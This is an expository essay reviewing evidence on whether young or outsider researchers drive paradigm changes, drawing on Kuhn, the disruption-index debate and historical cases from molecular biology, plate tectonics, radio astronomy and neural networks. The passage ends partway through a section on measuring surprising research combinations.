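# Researchers' backgrounds and paradigm change in science and in AI safety research

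## What is a paradigm change, and which differences between researchers might matter to it?

In the history and philosophy of science, a paradigm is the set of shared theories, methods, standards and model solutions from which researchers in a field learn what to study and what counts as an answer. A paradigm change happens when one such set replaces another across the field, as when astronomers gave up Ptolemy's Earth-centred system for Copernicus's Sun-centred one. Thomas Kuhn popularised the word in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), where he also remarked that the people who bring about such changes are usually young or new to their field.

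If Kuhn was right, who works in a field affects what the field can find out, so anyone who hires or funds researchers has a reason to care. The question has become important in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Several programmes there have sought out people who think differently, and researchers still disagree about whether the field has a paradigm at all. But Kuhn's remark is only one sentence long, and it is easy to read too much into it.

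### Kuhn's account, step by step

Most research is what Kuhn calls normal science, in which researchers take the paradigm for granted and use it to solve puzzles. When a researcher fails to solve one, colleagues blame the researcher before they blame the theory. Kuhn compares this to the proverb that a poor carpenter blames his tools.

An anomaly is a result that does not fit what the paradigm leads people to expect. Every paradigm has some, and researchers mostly live with them. For sixty years after Newton's original computation, his theory predicted only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee (the point of its orbit closest to the Earth). A few people proposed changing the inverse-square law of gravity, but hardly anyone took them seriously, and in 1750 Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply the theory. Mercury's orbit also disagreed with Newton's theory,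 and physicists put up with that too, but explaining it turned out to require general relativity. Nobody could have told the two cases apart in advance. A newcomer who treats every anomaly as a reason to abandon the paradigm will therefore be wrong most of the time. Kuhn similarly says that scientists who stop to examine every anomaly seldom get significant work done.

Kuhn doubts that there is a general answer to what turns an anomaly into a crisis, but he gives some typical circumstances. The anomaly may touch a basic assumption of the paradigm, block something people need in practice (calendar design, in Copernicus's case), or go unsolved for too long. Then more of the field's eminent people work on it, each modifying the theory in a slightly different way, until practitioners no longer quite agree on what the paradigm is. In the months before Heisenberg's paper on matrix mechanics, Wolfgang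 Pauli wrote to a friend that he wished he had become a movie comedian and had never heard of physics.

Some crises end when normal science handles the problem after all, and others when researchers shelve it for a later generation with better tools. In the rest, somebody proposes a rival paradigm and a battle over its acceptance follows. Kuhn insists that scientists drop a failed paradigm only when they have another to take up, and that they judge the two against nature and against each other. Argument and experiment cannot force the choice, because the two camps disagree partly about which problems matter and what a solution looks like, and Kuhn says no standard is higher than the assent of the relevant community.

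Paradigm changes vary in size. The discovery of X-rays overturned a paradigm for physicists who worked on cathode rays, but Kuhn notes that astronomers could accept X-rays as a mere addition to knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* lists whether all revolutions share a structure as an open question. Kuhn himself moved late in his career from a historical philosophy of science to an evolutionary one, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn*.

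Kuhn's remark about youth concerns the people who invent a rival paradigm. He writes that these inventors have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field whose paradigm they change". He reasons that such people have little prior practice committing them to the old rules, so they more readily see that the rules no longer work and think of others.

Kuhn's evidence is thin, as he admits. In a footnote, he calls the point about youth a cliché and writes that a glance at almost any list of fundamental contributions will give "impressionistic confirmation", but that the generalisation badly needs systematic investigation. The only data he cites are from Harvey Lehman's *Age and Achievement* (1953), and he notes that Lehman did not try to single out the contributions that reconceived a field. The footnote contains no evidence for the other half of his remark, about newness to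 the field. A few lines before the remark, Kuhn also places the new idea in the mind of someone "deeply immersed in crisis", which is hard to square with the innovator being an outsider. His newcomers know exactly where the field's trouble is, even though they have not practised its old rules for long.

### Kinds of background

The phrase "young or new" combines two different characteristics. A 25-year-old doctoral student who trained in the field from the start is young and has barely begun to publish, but she learned the paradigm from the field's own textbooks. A 50-year-old chemist who moves into biology is new to the field but has thirty years of habits from another one. "New" can mean new to research or new to the field, and studies that measure one tell us little about the other.

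Disciplinary background, the field in which a person trained, might also matter, usually because of what people bring with them more than their freedom from old commitments. Duede and Evans (2021), in *The Social Abduction of Science*, argue that insiders can recognise an anomaly because only someone with firm expectations can find them violated. When Röntgen saw a screen glow across the room from his tubes in 1895, anybody could have noticed the glow, but only a specialist would have known that magnets should deflect cathode rays and that they were not deflecting whatever caused this glow. Insiders are also the least likely to know of a pattern from elsewhere that would make the anomaly unsurprising, while outsiders may know one. Duede and Evans therefore argue that discovery happens in long conversations between the two. They treat "insider" and "outsider" as relative roles, since the same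 person is an insider in one area of science and an outsider in another.

Institutional position covers rank, employer, job security and access to money and equipment. It affects what researchers can safely say and who will listen to them. These two effects can conflict. A junior researcher at an obscure institute, for example, has less reputation tied to the old view but also less chance of getting a hearing for a new one.

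Demographic background means gender, ethnicity, nationality or social class. Kuhn's remark is not about any of these, so an argument that they matter to paradigm change needs another basis, such as the idea that people's lives affect which problems they notice.

The last category is shared beliefs about which problems are tractable, whom to read and what a good experiment looks like. These matter most directly, since a paradigm partly consists of them, and they are the hardest to observe. A community is an epistemic monoculture if its members share so many of these beliefs that they tend to make the same mistakes.

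A person can be an outsider on one of these counts and an insider on another. Kuhn came to the history and philosophy of science from outside the discipline, having trained as a physicist at Harvard, but he was very well placed institutionally. He had the support of Harvard's president, James Conant, and spent three years as a Junior Fellow of Harvard's Society of Fellows. He writes in his preface that without the freedom of those years, the move to a new field would have been far more difficult and might not have happened.

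A group can also be varied in one respect and uniform in another. Suppose a laboratory has twelve people from nine countries, half of them women, who all took doctorates in one subfield under supervisors who had themselves trained together. The group is varied by nationality and gender but uniform by discipline, and quite possibly uniform in its beliefs about what a good result looks like. A group of twelve men from one city that includes a biologist, a lawyer, a statistician and an engineer is varied by discipline but uniform by gender and home city. Whether either group is diverse depends on which respect is meant. In practice the kinds of background may be correlated, because universities in different countries teach different traditions, but the strength of the correlation has to be measured in each field.

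### Three claims, and two places where background could act

People who say that a science needs new kinds of researchers may mean any of the following.

1. New backgrounds are necessary: no paradigm change happens without them.
2. New backgrounds raise the probability of a paradigm change.
3. New backgrounds change which questions researchers study.

Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for the others. Suppose historians agreed on ten paradigm changes and found that newcomers were behind eight of them. The two exceptions would refute the claim of necessity. Whether the other eight supported the claim about probability would depend on how many researchers were newcomers. If eight in ten active researchers were, which is possible in a fast-growing field, then newcomers were no more likely than anyone else to produce a paradigm change. Kuhn's glance down a list of great contributions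 doesn't account for this, since the list leaves out all the young people who contributed nothing fundamental.

The claim about questions can be true even if the other two are false. For example, medical researchers could start to study a disease that their predecessors neglected, using the same theories, kind of trial and standard of proof. That may be a very good thing, but it doesn't change the paradigm.

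Researchers' backgrounds could also matter at two different points, the origin of an idea and its acceptance. Philosophers of science once sharply separated the "context of discovery", which they left to psychologists and historians, from the "context of justification", which they studied themselves. The distinction is useful even if one doesn't accept the whole doctrine. Some ideas originate well before their field is ready to debate them. Thomas Young published his first accounts of the wave theory of light when the crisis in optics was barely visible, and Lavoisier deposited his sealed note with the French Academy before the full extent of the trouble in chemistry was known.

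Youth might matter to both the origin of new ideas and their acceptance, for different reasons. Kuhn's own remark is about origin. But he also took up a saying of the physicist Max Planck about acceptance, which Duede and Evans quote, that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a generation grows up that is used to it. If Planck was right and Kuhn's remark was wrong, a field would still need a steady supply of young people, though the new ideas could come from anyone. An organisation that recruited outsiders for their ideas, but left insiders to decide which ideas count, would change where ideas come from but not how they are accepted.

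### How studies measure change

Nobody can analyze forty million papers the way a historian would, so large studies use proxies. Most rely on publication records. *Triadic Novelty* (Ai, Steinberg and colleagues, 2025) reviews the few main types.

One way to measure a paper's novelty is to look for atypical combinations. The analyst lists the pairs of sources or topics that the paper brings together and checks whether each pair occurs in the literature more or less often than expected by chance. A paper with rare pairs counts as novel. The result is usually one number, such as a percentile, and Ai and colleagues object that one number doesn't distinguish between kinds of novelty. They separate papers that introduce a new topic, papers that link distant topics, and papers that strengthen a weak link. In research on philanthropy and nonprofit organisations, they found that papers linking distant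 topics were cited steadily, while papers introducing new topics often received few citations unless others later took up the topic.

Citation counts, the oldest proxy, measure recognition, which depends on the author's visibility and the discipline's gatekeepers and can come late. A count taken five years after publication will miss an idea that the field resisted for ten. On Kuhn's account, we should expect such resistance to papers that challenge a paradigm.

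The disruption index, also called the CD index (for consolidation and disruption), is an attempt to get at something closer to replacement. It depends on whether later researchers cite a work instead of its sources or together with them. Take one paper and look at everything published within a set period afterwards, often five years. Then

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where

- a is the number of later papers that cite the work and none of its sources,
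- b is the number that cite the work and at least one of its sources,
- c is the number that cite at least one of its sources and leave the work itself out.

If a = 6, b = 2 and c = 2, then D = (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 2) = 4/10 = 0.4. A score of +1 means that everyone who cited the work cited none of its sources, and −1 means that everyone who cited either the work or its sources cited both.

The index can give the same score to papers with very different numbers of citations. A paper with a = 600, b = 200 and c = 200 again scores 0.4, and so does a paper with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 3, although the first has 800 citations and the second has two. Papers with no recorded sources are a more awkward problem. For these, b and c are zero by definition, so D = a/a, and the paper scores a perfect 1 as soon as anybody cites it.

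Novelty is also different from disruption. According to Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative*, Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin and colleagues found that scientists keep producing novel work as they age, but their work becomes less disruptive.

None of these three measures detects a paradigm change, because they score papers one at a time, while a paradigm change happens over years as members of a community come to work by different standards. A researcher can combine two distant topics using orthodox methods. A widely used software tool can score high on disruption because its users cite it but not the work it builds on. Work that does challenge a paradigm could also score low. While paradigms compete, people compare them, so they will often cite the new work together with the older work it attacks, which raises b and makes the new paper look like consolidation. According to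 *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors conclude that high scores in the social sciences usually reflect relabelled ideas, missing citations or subfields that don't engage with each other's arguments. The measures are still useful for comparing large groups of papers, but a difference of a few hundredths does not show how many paradigm changes occurred.

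### Is disruption really declining?

The best-known and most contested use of the index is a 2023 analysis in *Nature* of about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk. They found that the average score had fallen steeply since 1945 in every broad field. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, summarise the fall as around 90%. The result reached Congressional hearings and White House speeches.

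Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the fall to papers with no recorded references, which would mean that it mostly reflects better record-keeping. A bug in a plotting library had dropped the highest values from two of the original charts, so the charts omitted some 972,000 papers and 142,000 patents that scored exactly 1, though the analysis still included them. In the databases whose reference lists Holst and colleagues could inspect, most of these entries listed no references, and they made up a shrinking share of the record over time. When Holst and colleagues opened 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents, they found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references, which the database had lost. Once they removed the zero-reference entries, the decline disappeared for papers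 and shrank for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, concede little beyond the plotting fault. They took the critics' preferred database, SciSciNet, left out every paper without references, and still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they ran the critics' statistical model on the original data from the Web of Science, a commercial database, they got a drop of 0.082 for papers, which they compare to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel winner's. They also object that a fifth of the SciSciNet sample they could match to other records was not research, and included editorials, obituaries, *For Dummies* guides and Dr. Seuss books. Of the critics' 100 hand-checked papers, 48 were also in the Web of Science, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there.

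That last check is a good reply to the 93% figure, because it suggests that the lost references were largely a problem with SciSciNet. The appeal to statistical significance is weaker. With more than twenty million papers, almost any slope is significant, so the argument has to be about the slope's size, and the two camps may be describing the same change on different scales. By Park and colleagues' own figures, a shift of 0.082 on a scale from −1 to +1 would move a median paper to the 93rd percentile. Scores must therefore be tightly bunched, and a line that looks nearly flat on a chart of averages can represent a large change in rank.

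Other objections do not depend on the zero-reference papers. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, dispute the decline for patents. They found that many patent citations were missing from the data and that, with these restored, disruption rises in several areas of technology, according to *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), a preprint by Alexander Petersen and colleagues. In the published version, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue that the index should fall anyway, because more papers with longer reference lists mean more chances to cite any given source. In the worked example, raising c from 2 to 12 and changing nothing else lowers D from 0.4 to 0.2, although nobody has changed their opinion of the work. Park and colleagues answer that nearly 100 other studies have found a decline, some of them without using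 citations. Several also found disruption rising in young fields such as AI, which a purely mechanical decline would not produce.

*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on 12 August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title to say that dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, though Vincent Ginis, who led the work, told his university, VUB (2026), that almost the entire decline goes away. He added that this does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. Funk said through INSEAD, the business school where Park works, that the finding holds every time they test it. Holst and colleagues have since posted a further reply. Curry and Waltman point out that outsiders cannot easily check who is right because the Web of Science data are closed. On 22 October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was still not fully resolved, but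 that there were signs of a possible compromise.

The trend over time matters less when asking who produces disruptive work, because a study can compare newcomers with veterans in the same field and year, and any drift in the average since 1945 does not affect that comparison. The comparison still depends on the reference lists. If newcomers publish more often in journals whose references the databases record badly, their papers will look disruptive for the same reason that papers from the 1940s did.

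## What do historical cases show about who starts scientific revolutions?

Historians can trace the ideas behind a single revolution to their sources, which citation counts don't allow. Many of the best-known stories centre on an outsider, such as a physicist who moved into biology or a meteorologist who challenged geologists. But most of these outsiders depended heavily on insiders, and a list of such stories doesn't show whether outsiders are more likely than insiders to start a revolution.

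### Physicists in early molecular biology

The theoretical physicist Max Delbrück turned to biology after Niels Bohr suggested in a 1932 lecture that life might involve principles physics had not yet found. In Berlin he worked with the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky, who had measured how often X-rays caused mutations in fruit flies. Delbrück used these measurements to argue that a gene is a molecule and that a mutation is a jump from one stable arrangement of its atoms to another.

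Delbrück moved to California in 1937 and began studying bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, which the biochemist Emory Ellis there already had a way to grow and count. His best-known experiment, done with the microbiologist Salvador Luria in 1943, tested why a few bacteria survive a phage attack. If contact with the virus makes some bacteria resistant, each bacterium has the same small chance of becoming resistant, and separate cultures should have similar numbers of survivors (a variance about equal to the mean). If resistance comes from earlier mutations, one that happens early leaves a large family of resistant descendants, and a few cultures should have far more survivors than the rest. The counts varied widely, which showed that the mutations had happened before the bacteria met the virus. Luria thought of the experiment and Delbrück worked out the mathematics.

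Francis Crick studied physics and worked on naval mines during the war before he moved into biology. He had helped work out how a helical molecule scatters X-rays, so he could infer from Rosalind Franklin's diffraction data that DNA's two chains run in opposite directions. His partner, James Watson, was a biologist and a former student of Luria's. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had found that DNA contains about as much adenine as thymine, and as much guanine as cytosine. Watson could not pair these bases correctly until the chemist Jerry Donohue told him that the textbooks showed some of them in the wrong form.

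Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur*, an essay in praise of outsiders, attributes Crick's success to concepts he imported from physics rather than to mastery of biochemical technique. That is a fair account of Crick, but discovering the double helix also required several people who had mastered chemistry. And Delbrück never found the new principles he had entered biology to look for, because DNA turned out to carry inheritance through ordinary chemistry.

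### Wegener and the moving continents

Alfred Wegener was a meteorologist with a doctorate in astronomy and no formal training in geology. In 1912 he proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. His evidence included the fit of opposite coastlines and matching fossils on either side of the oceans. Geologists and palaeontologists had collected most of this evidence.

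Many geologists scorned Wegener's hypothesis. *The benefits of being a maverick* (Durakiewicz, 2022) recounts that Rollin Chamberlin of the University of Chicago called it "foot-loose" and said that it took "considerable liberty with our globe". But the critics also had a good argument. Wegener needed a force that could push continents through the ocean floor, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener suggested were much too weak.

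When Wegener died in 1930, most geologists were unpersuaded. In the 1950s, British geophysicists used the magnetism of old rocks to work out where the continents had been when the rocks formed, and the results were easier to explain if the continents had moved. Harry Hess, a Princeton geologist, then proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. In 1966 and 1967, evidence from magnetic surveys, seismology and marine geology supported spreading, and most earth scientists had adopted plate tectonics by the early 1970s.

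Wegener did not introduce plate tectonics, although Durakiewicz credits him with it. In plate tectonics, the continents ride on plates that include the ocean floor, so they don't have to plough through it, and Jeffreys's objection no longer applies. Wegener, an outsider, originated the correct idea that continents move, but he was wrong about how. About fifty years later, specialists made his idea into a theory that their colleagues could accept.

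### Engineers in radio astronomy

Karl Jansky joined Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1928, where his job was to find the cause of static on transatlantic radio telephone calls. He built a large rotating antenna and traced most of the static to thunderstorms. He also detected a faint, steady hiss that peaked about four minutes earlier each day. Jansky first suspected the Sun, but Melvin Skellett, a colleague who knew astronomy, pointed out that the Earth takes 23 hours and 56 minutes to turn once relative to the stars. The source therefore had to be outside the solar system, and Jansky placed it in the Milky Way.

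Duede and Evans expect an insider to notice the anomaly and an outsider to supply the pattern that explains it. Jansky's case fits if he counts as the insider, since he knew what radio static should sound like and the astronomer knew about the stars. But people remember him as the outsider because his discovery turned out to be about astronomy.

Few astronomers followed up Karl Jansky's discovery of radio waves from the Milky Way. Grote Reber, a radio engineer, built a nine-metre dish in his yard in Wheaton, Illinois, in 1937, at his own expense, and used it to map the radio sky. The Dutch astronomer Jan Oort realised that a radio signal at one known wavelength would be useful, because its shift would show how fast the gas emitting it was moving. He asked his student Hendrik van de Hulst to look for one, and in 1944 van de Hulst predicted that hydrogen would emit at 21 centimetres. Physicists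 at Harvard detected this signal in 1951, and astronomers used it to trace the arms of the galaxy.

Jansky and Reber gave astronomers a new way to observe the galaxy, which raised many new questions, but they did not replace any theory of it. Some of the later answers helped overturn the steady-state model of the universe. Still, Jansky and Reber's own work is much better evidence that outsiders change what a field studies than that they change its paradigm.

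### Psychologists and neural networks

A neural network is a computer model that learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published an early one, the perceptron, in 1958. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked in mainstream AI, where most researchers at the time wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. In 1969 they proved that perceptrons with one layer of adjustable connections can't learn some simple distinctions, and many researchers lost interest.

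Psychologists did much to sustain research on neural networks because they wanted a model of how people learn. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks with several layers could learn useful internal representations by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and Hinton had studied experimental psychology before his doctorate in AI. John Hopfield, who later shared a Nobel Prize with Hinton, was a physicist who entered neuroscience in his forties and used methods from physics to show how a network could store memories.

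Seppo Linnainmaa had already described the central calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos had proposed using it for neural networks in the 1970s. Neither was a psychologist. The psychologists contributed by seeing what the method could do for a problem they cared about. The rest of the AI field adopted the approach only after 2012, when Hinton and two students used it to win an image-recognition contest. To win, they needed faster chips and over a million labelled images, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had collected. By 2012 Hinton had been a computer scientist for some thirty years, so whether an outsider made this revolution depends on whether one considers his field at the time or his earlier background in psychology.

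### Planck's revolution from the inside

Max Planck was 42 in 1900 and a full professor of physics in Berlin. He was an authority on thermodynamics and had spent several years studying how much light a hot body gives off at each wavelength. Berlin experimenters told him that their latest measurements at long wavelengths did not fit the accepted formula. Planck found a formula that did fit, but deriving it took what he later called an act of desperation. He had to treat energy as if it came in small, fixed portions and use a statistical method of Ludwig Boltzmann's that he had long resisted.

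Works in Progress includes Planck's discovery in its case for outsiders, although Planck was as much an insider as any physicist. The quantum revolution supports that case better if Planck didn't start it. Kuhn argued in a later book that Planck did not mean in 1900 that energy really comes in portions, and that Einstein and others drew that conclusion a few years later. If Kuhn is right, the revolution began with Einstein, who was a 26-year-old patent examiner in 1905, and not with Planck, who was 42 in 1900. Einstein had no university post, but he had trained as a physicist and was working on a problem that physicists already had.

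Planck's case refutes the claim that only people new to a field can start a revolution in it, unless one accepts Kuhn's later reading, which credits Einstein instead. On that reading, the claim can still be true only if Einstein counts as new to physics. The claim that newcomers are more likely to start revolutions is harder to test.

### Counting the outsiders who failed

If outsiders made six of ten revolutions, whether that shows an advantage depends on how many outsiders tried. The table assumes 1,000 attempts in total and varies only the outsiders' share of them.

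| Outsiders' share of attempts | Outsiders' success rate | Insiders' success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 of 300 (2.0%) | 4 of 700 (0.6%) |
| 60% | 6 of 600 (1.0%) | 4 of 400 (1.0%) |
| 90% | 6 of 900 (0.7%) | 4 of 100 (4.0%) |

The same ten revolutions are consistent with outsiders being more than three times as likely to succeed as insiders, or one-sixth as likely, depending on how many in each group tried and failed. Studying only the successes selects on the outcome, and more detail about them won't reveal the number of failures.

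It is very hard to find out how many people have tried to start a scientific revolution, and the gaps in the record probably make outsiders look more successful than they were. An established scientist's failed theory usually leaves papers and rebuttals, but an amateur's may have appeared only in letters that were later thrown away, so historians know about more of the insiders' failures than the outsiders'.

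In its own count of roughly 200 winners of five prizes in computing and neuroscience, Works in Progress found 18 whose prize citations connect AI with brain science, and 14 of them had at least partly interdisciplinary training. The count leaves out everyone who tried to connect the two fields and won nothing. It also selects people who won prizes for work across two fields, and they may be more likely than other winners to have trained in more than one.

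A broad definition of an outsider can produce the same result. Works in Progress counts anyone who comes from another discipline, works outside established institutions or is early in their career. If each description fitted 40% of scientists, and the three were independent, then 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of all scientists would be outsiders. On average, outsiders would then make about 78% of revolutions even if being an outsider made no difference.

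*Marginality and Innovation in Science*, by Thomas Gieryn and Richard Hirsh (1983), used a better design. It compared the scientists responsible for innovations in one new field, X-ray astronomy, with others in the field on several indicators of marginality. The innovators were not consistently more marginal. This is good evidence against a large general effect of marginality, but X-ray astronomy is an unusual test case. So many of the people who built it were physicists who had moved in from elsewhere that having moved may do little to distinguish the innovators.

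The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton challenged the finding in a two-page reply, *Is the marginality effect all that marginal?* (1984), and Gieryn and Hirsh answered him. Not all of Simonton's own results favour outsiders. In a study of 314 famous people from many walks of life, which he summarises in *Abstracts 1-199*, the most eminent had biographies that were neither typical nor marginal for their field, and if anything were very slightly closer to typical.

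The best evidence that being an outsider helps comes from a setting where someone recorded the attempts. Between 2001 and 2004, 26 large companies, mostly in drugs and chemicals, posted 166 problems they had not solved on InnoCentive, a website open to scientists anywhere. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* analyses these problems and more than 12,000 scientists. Solvers were more likely to submit a winning solution the further their expertise was from the problem's field.

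That advantage is real and doesn't come from counting only the winners, but it may not carry over to revolutions. The companies' own specialists had already tried these problems and failed, so the contest excluded problems that insiders found easy. The companies had also defined each problem and knew how to recognise a solution. During a paradigm change, scientists disagree about what the problems are and what counts as solving them.

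### Were the revolutionaries young?

Age is easier to check than outsider status. In *Reflections on Method in Philosophy of Science*, the philosopher K. Brad Wray describes looking up how old the scientists behind the revolutions Kuhn discusses were when they published their discoveries or told friends about them. Middle-aged scientists made more of the discoveries than any other age group. Wray suspects this is because scientists publish most in middle age and tend to do their best work when they produce the most. If middle-aged scientists make more attempts, their larger share of revolutions doesn't mean that each of their attempts is more likely to succeed.

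A scientist's age at a discovery also depends on whether we date the idea or its publication. Darwin was 29 when he thought of natural selection and 50 when he published *On the Origin of Species*. Nintil's research review, *Age and science*, describes a study by Dietrich and Srinivasan (2011) which found that most Nobel laureates had the insight behind their prize in their twenties or early thirties. This is weaker support for Kuhn than it seems, because the study again covers only winners. According to the review, the committee also can't give the prize to the dead, which favours people who did their best work early.

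The physicists who made major discoveries around the time of quantum mechanics were unusually young. *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (2011) reports that the age at which Nobel laureates did their great work varies more between periods than between fields, and varies with how long training takes and how much of the important work is theoretical. Whatever he thought of the old theory, a young physicist in 1925 may have had an advantage because there was less to learn before doing something new.

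### Why scientists change fields

Outsiders don't enter a field at random. *Social Factors in the Origins of a New Science*, by Joseph Ben-David and Randall Collins (1966), examined why experimental psychology became a discipline in Germany in the late nineteenth century, when scholars in several countries had the necessary ideas. They traced which psychologists had taught which others in Germany, France, Britain and the United States. They found a continuous line of teachers and students in Germany but mostly isolated people elsewhere, until American students brought the discipline home from Germany.

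Ben-David and Collins base their explanation on the academic job market. German physiology had expanded quickly and young men had filled its chairs, so the next generation had poor prospects. Philosophy had more openings but less prestige. A physiologist such as Wilhelm Wundt could take a chair in philosophy and keep his scientific standing by applying laboratory methods to philosophers' questions about the mind. Ben-David and Collins call this role hybridisation. Wundt opened his laboratory in Leipzig in 1879 and trained many students there.

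Ben-David and Collins's study is stronger than a list of founders because it includes countries where the discipline failed to appear. However, four countries is a very small sample, and they differed in many other ways. If Ben-David and Collins are right, a field gets a new kind of researcher when people have a reason to move into it and a post to move to, and one newcomer with a good idea achieves little without students. Jansky is an example. Bell Labs put him on other work, and radio astronomy grew only after the Second World War, when physicists and engineers who had worked on radar needed new work.

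### Less attached, or better equipped?

There are two main explanations for why an outsider might do well. Kuhn's is that outsiders are less committed to existing theory. Works in Progress makes the same argument, and Gieryn and Hirsh describe the supposed benefit as a useful ignorance of what specialists assume. The other explanation is that outsiders bring an instrument or method that insiders lack.

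The two explanations make different predictions. If the advantage comes from freedom from the old theory, an outsider with no special tools should still do well, and insiders who learn a new tool should still lag behind. If it comes from the tool, anyone who has the tool should benefit, and the advantage should shrink as more people learn to use it.

The radio engineers are the clearest case of newcomers contributing through their tools rather than their freedom from old theories. Jansky needed an antenna to detect radio noise from the galaxy, but he didn't need to be free of existing theories about it. Astronomers such as Oort, who were trained in the old astronomy, did important work as soon as they could use radio. Delbrück brought mathematics, but he also had a strong belief, taken from Bohr, that turned out to be wrong. Crick brought the theory of X-ray diffraction. Linus Pauling, one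 of the leading chemists of the day, also worked from X-ray data and published a structure for DNA weeks before Watson and Crick did. His structure was wrong, but few people would blame too much loyalty to an old theory of DNA. InnoCentive has similar examples, such as a concrete engineer who used vibration methods from construction to solve an oil contamination problem.

Wegener's case best supports the view that newcomers start revolutions because they are not committed to a field's existing theory. He brought no new instrument, but he took seriously a pattern that geologists had dismissed as a coincidence. Geologists did not accept that continents move until geophysicists supplied magnetic measurements. This suggests that a fresh view was enough to produce the idea but not to get it accepted, which required a new method.

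The neural-network psychologists don't fit either explanation well. They borrowed their mathematics, and they were at least as attached to their approach as their opponents were to symbolic AI. They kept working on it through long periods when most AI researchers thought it was a dead end. Their commitment came from psychology, and it was useful because it differed from everyone else's. An organisation looking for people without commitments would have missed them.

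The evidence therefore somewhat favors tools over detachment as an explanation for these outsiders' success, but it consists of a handful of famous cases, all of them successes. A third possible explanation is that people notice different things because of the lives they have led. This comes up mostly in discussions of the women who entered primatology, and none of these cases can test it.

### Do older scientists hold out?

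If attachment to the old theory is a serious obstacle, it should also slow acceptance, and older scientists should convert last. This is Planck's principle, which David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested in 1978 on British scientists' response to Darwin. They looked at when each scientist accepted that species evolve, which is a weaker claim than that they evolve by natural selection. According to Nintil, 50 of the 67 scientists had accepted evolution within ten years of the *Origin*. The average age was 39.6 for those who accepted it and 48.1 for those who did not. Age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance, and older converts took no longer than younger ones.

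Wray concludes that Planck's principle is a myth. This is true of the strong version, in which a theory has to wait for its opponents to die, since three quarters of the sample changed their minds within a decade. But the age gap of eight and a half years between the two groups suggests that age had some effect. If age explains "less than 10% of the variation", the correlation could be as high as about 0.3 (the square root of 0.1), which is a moderate effect.

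Later studies also disagree with each other. Nintil describes a study of 28 controversies between 1543 and the 1960s, covering almost 4,000 scientists, in which those younger than average were 1.6 times as likely to support the new idea. The correlation between age and acceptance varied widely, from −0.50 for Freud's psychoanalysis to close to zero in some other disputes. Diamond found that young scientists were no more likely than older ones to believe in polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out not to exist. This is a useful check because we can't tell from successful theories alone whether young scientists have good judgement or just like new ideas in general.

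The early acceptance of plate tectonics contradicts Planck's view that older scientists resist new theories. Peter Messeri (1988) examined the publications of 96 North American earth scientists. Those who accepted moving continents by 1963, when most colleagues still thought the idea absurd, had on average been in the profession nineteen years longer than those who had not. The gap narrowed from 1966, as the evidence came in, and then reversed. Messeri argues that backing an unpopular theory is risky and that senior scientists are better able to take the risk. Once the theory is respectable, the risk disappears, and younger scientists adopt it faster. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* also points to the older geologists' job security. The sociologist H. Gilman McCann found a similar sequence in the chemical revolution, where Lavoisier's first converts were middle-aged men close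 to him and younger scientists converted in large numbers only after 1785.

Messeri also checked the episode that had made Planck gloomy, which was the reception of his early work on thermodynamics rather than his quantum theory. By Planck's own account, his colleagues changed their minds in little more than ten years. Wilhelm Ostwald, one of his main opponents, was only five years older than Planck, and Boltzmann, who did much to win the argument for him, was fourteen years older.

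## Do outsiders and newcomers produce more disruptive work than insiders?

Unlike the historical cases, large publication databases include ordinary papers as well as famous ones, so researchers can measure what share of outsiders' papers did well. The results so far are mixed. Teams with many first-time authors score slightly higher on the disruption index, and papers that reach readers in a distant field are more often among the most cited. But scientists' work usually has less impact the further they move from their own expertise.

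### Writing for a distant field's readers

In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) tried to measure how much a paper would have surprised the scientists of its day. They used nearly 20 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. They described each paper by its contents (its subject keywords) and its contexts (the journals and conferences it cites).

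A paper can be surprising in one way and not in the other. One of the most cited papers of all time introduced a program for searching DNA and protein databases. It ranks in the 97th percentile for surprising contexts, because it drew on both computing and biology, but only in the 15th percentile for contents, because it did not report a surprising biological discovery.

To decide what counts as surprising, Shi and Evans built a model that predicts which combinations scientists will publish next year. The model gives each keyword a list of probabilities, one for each of several hidden dimensions that roughly match scientific fields. A combination is likely to appear if its keywords probably belong to the same dimension and if they are popular. In an earlier preprint, *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (2019), they define the novelty of a combination h as

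novelty(h) = −log Σ_d Π_{i∈h} θ_id

where θ_id is the probability that keyword i belongs to dimension d. The formula leaves out popularity, so a combination does not count as novel just because few people use its keywords.

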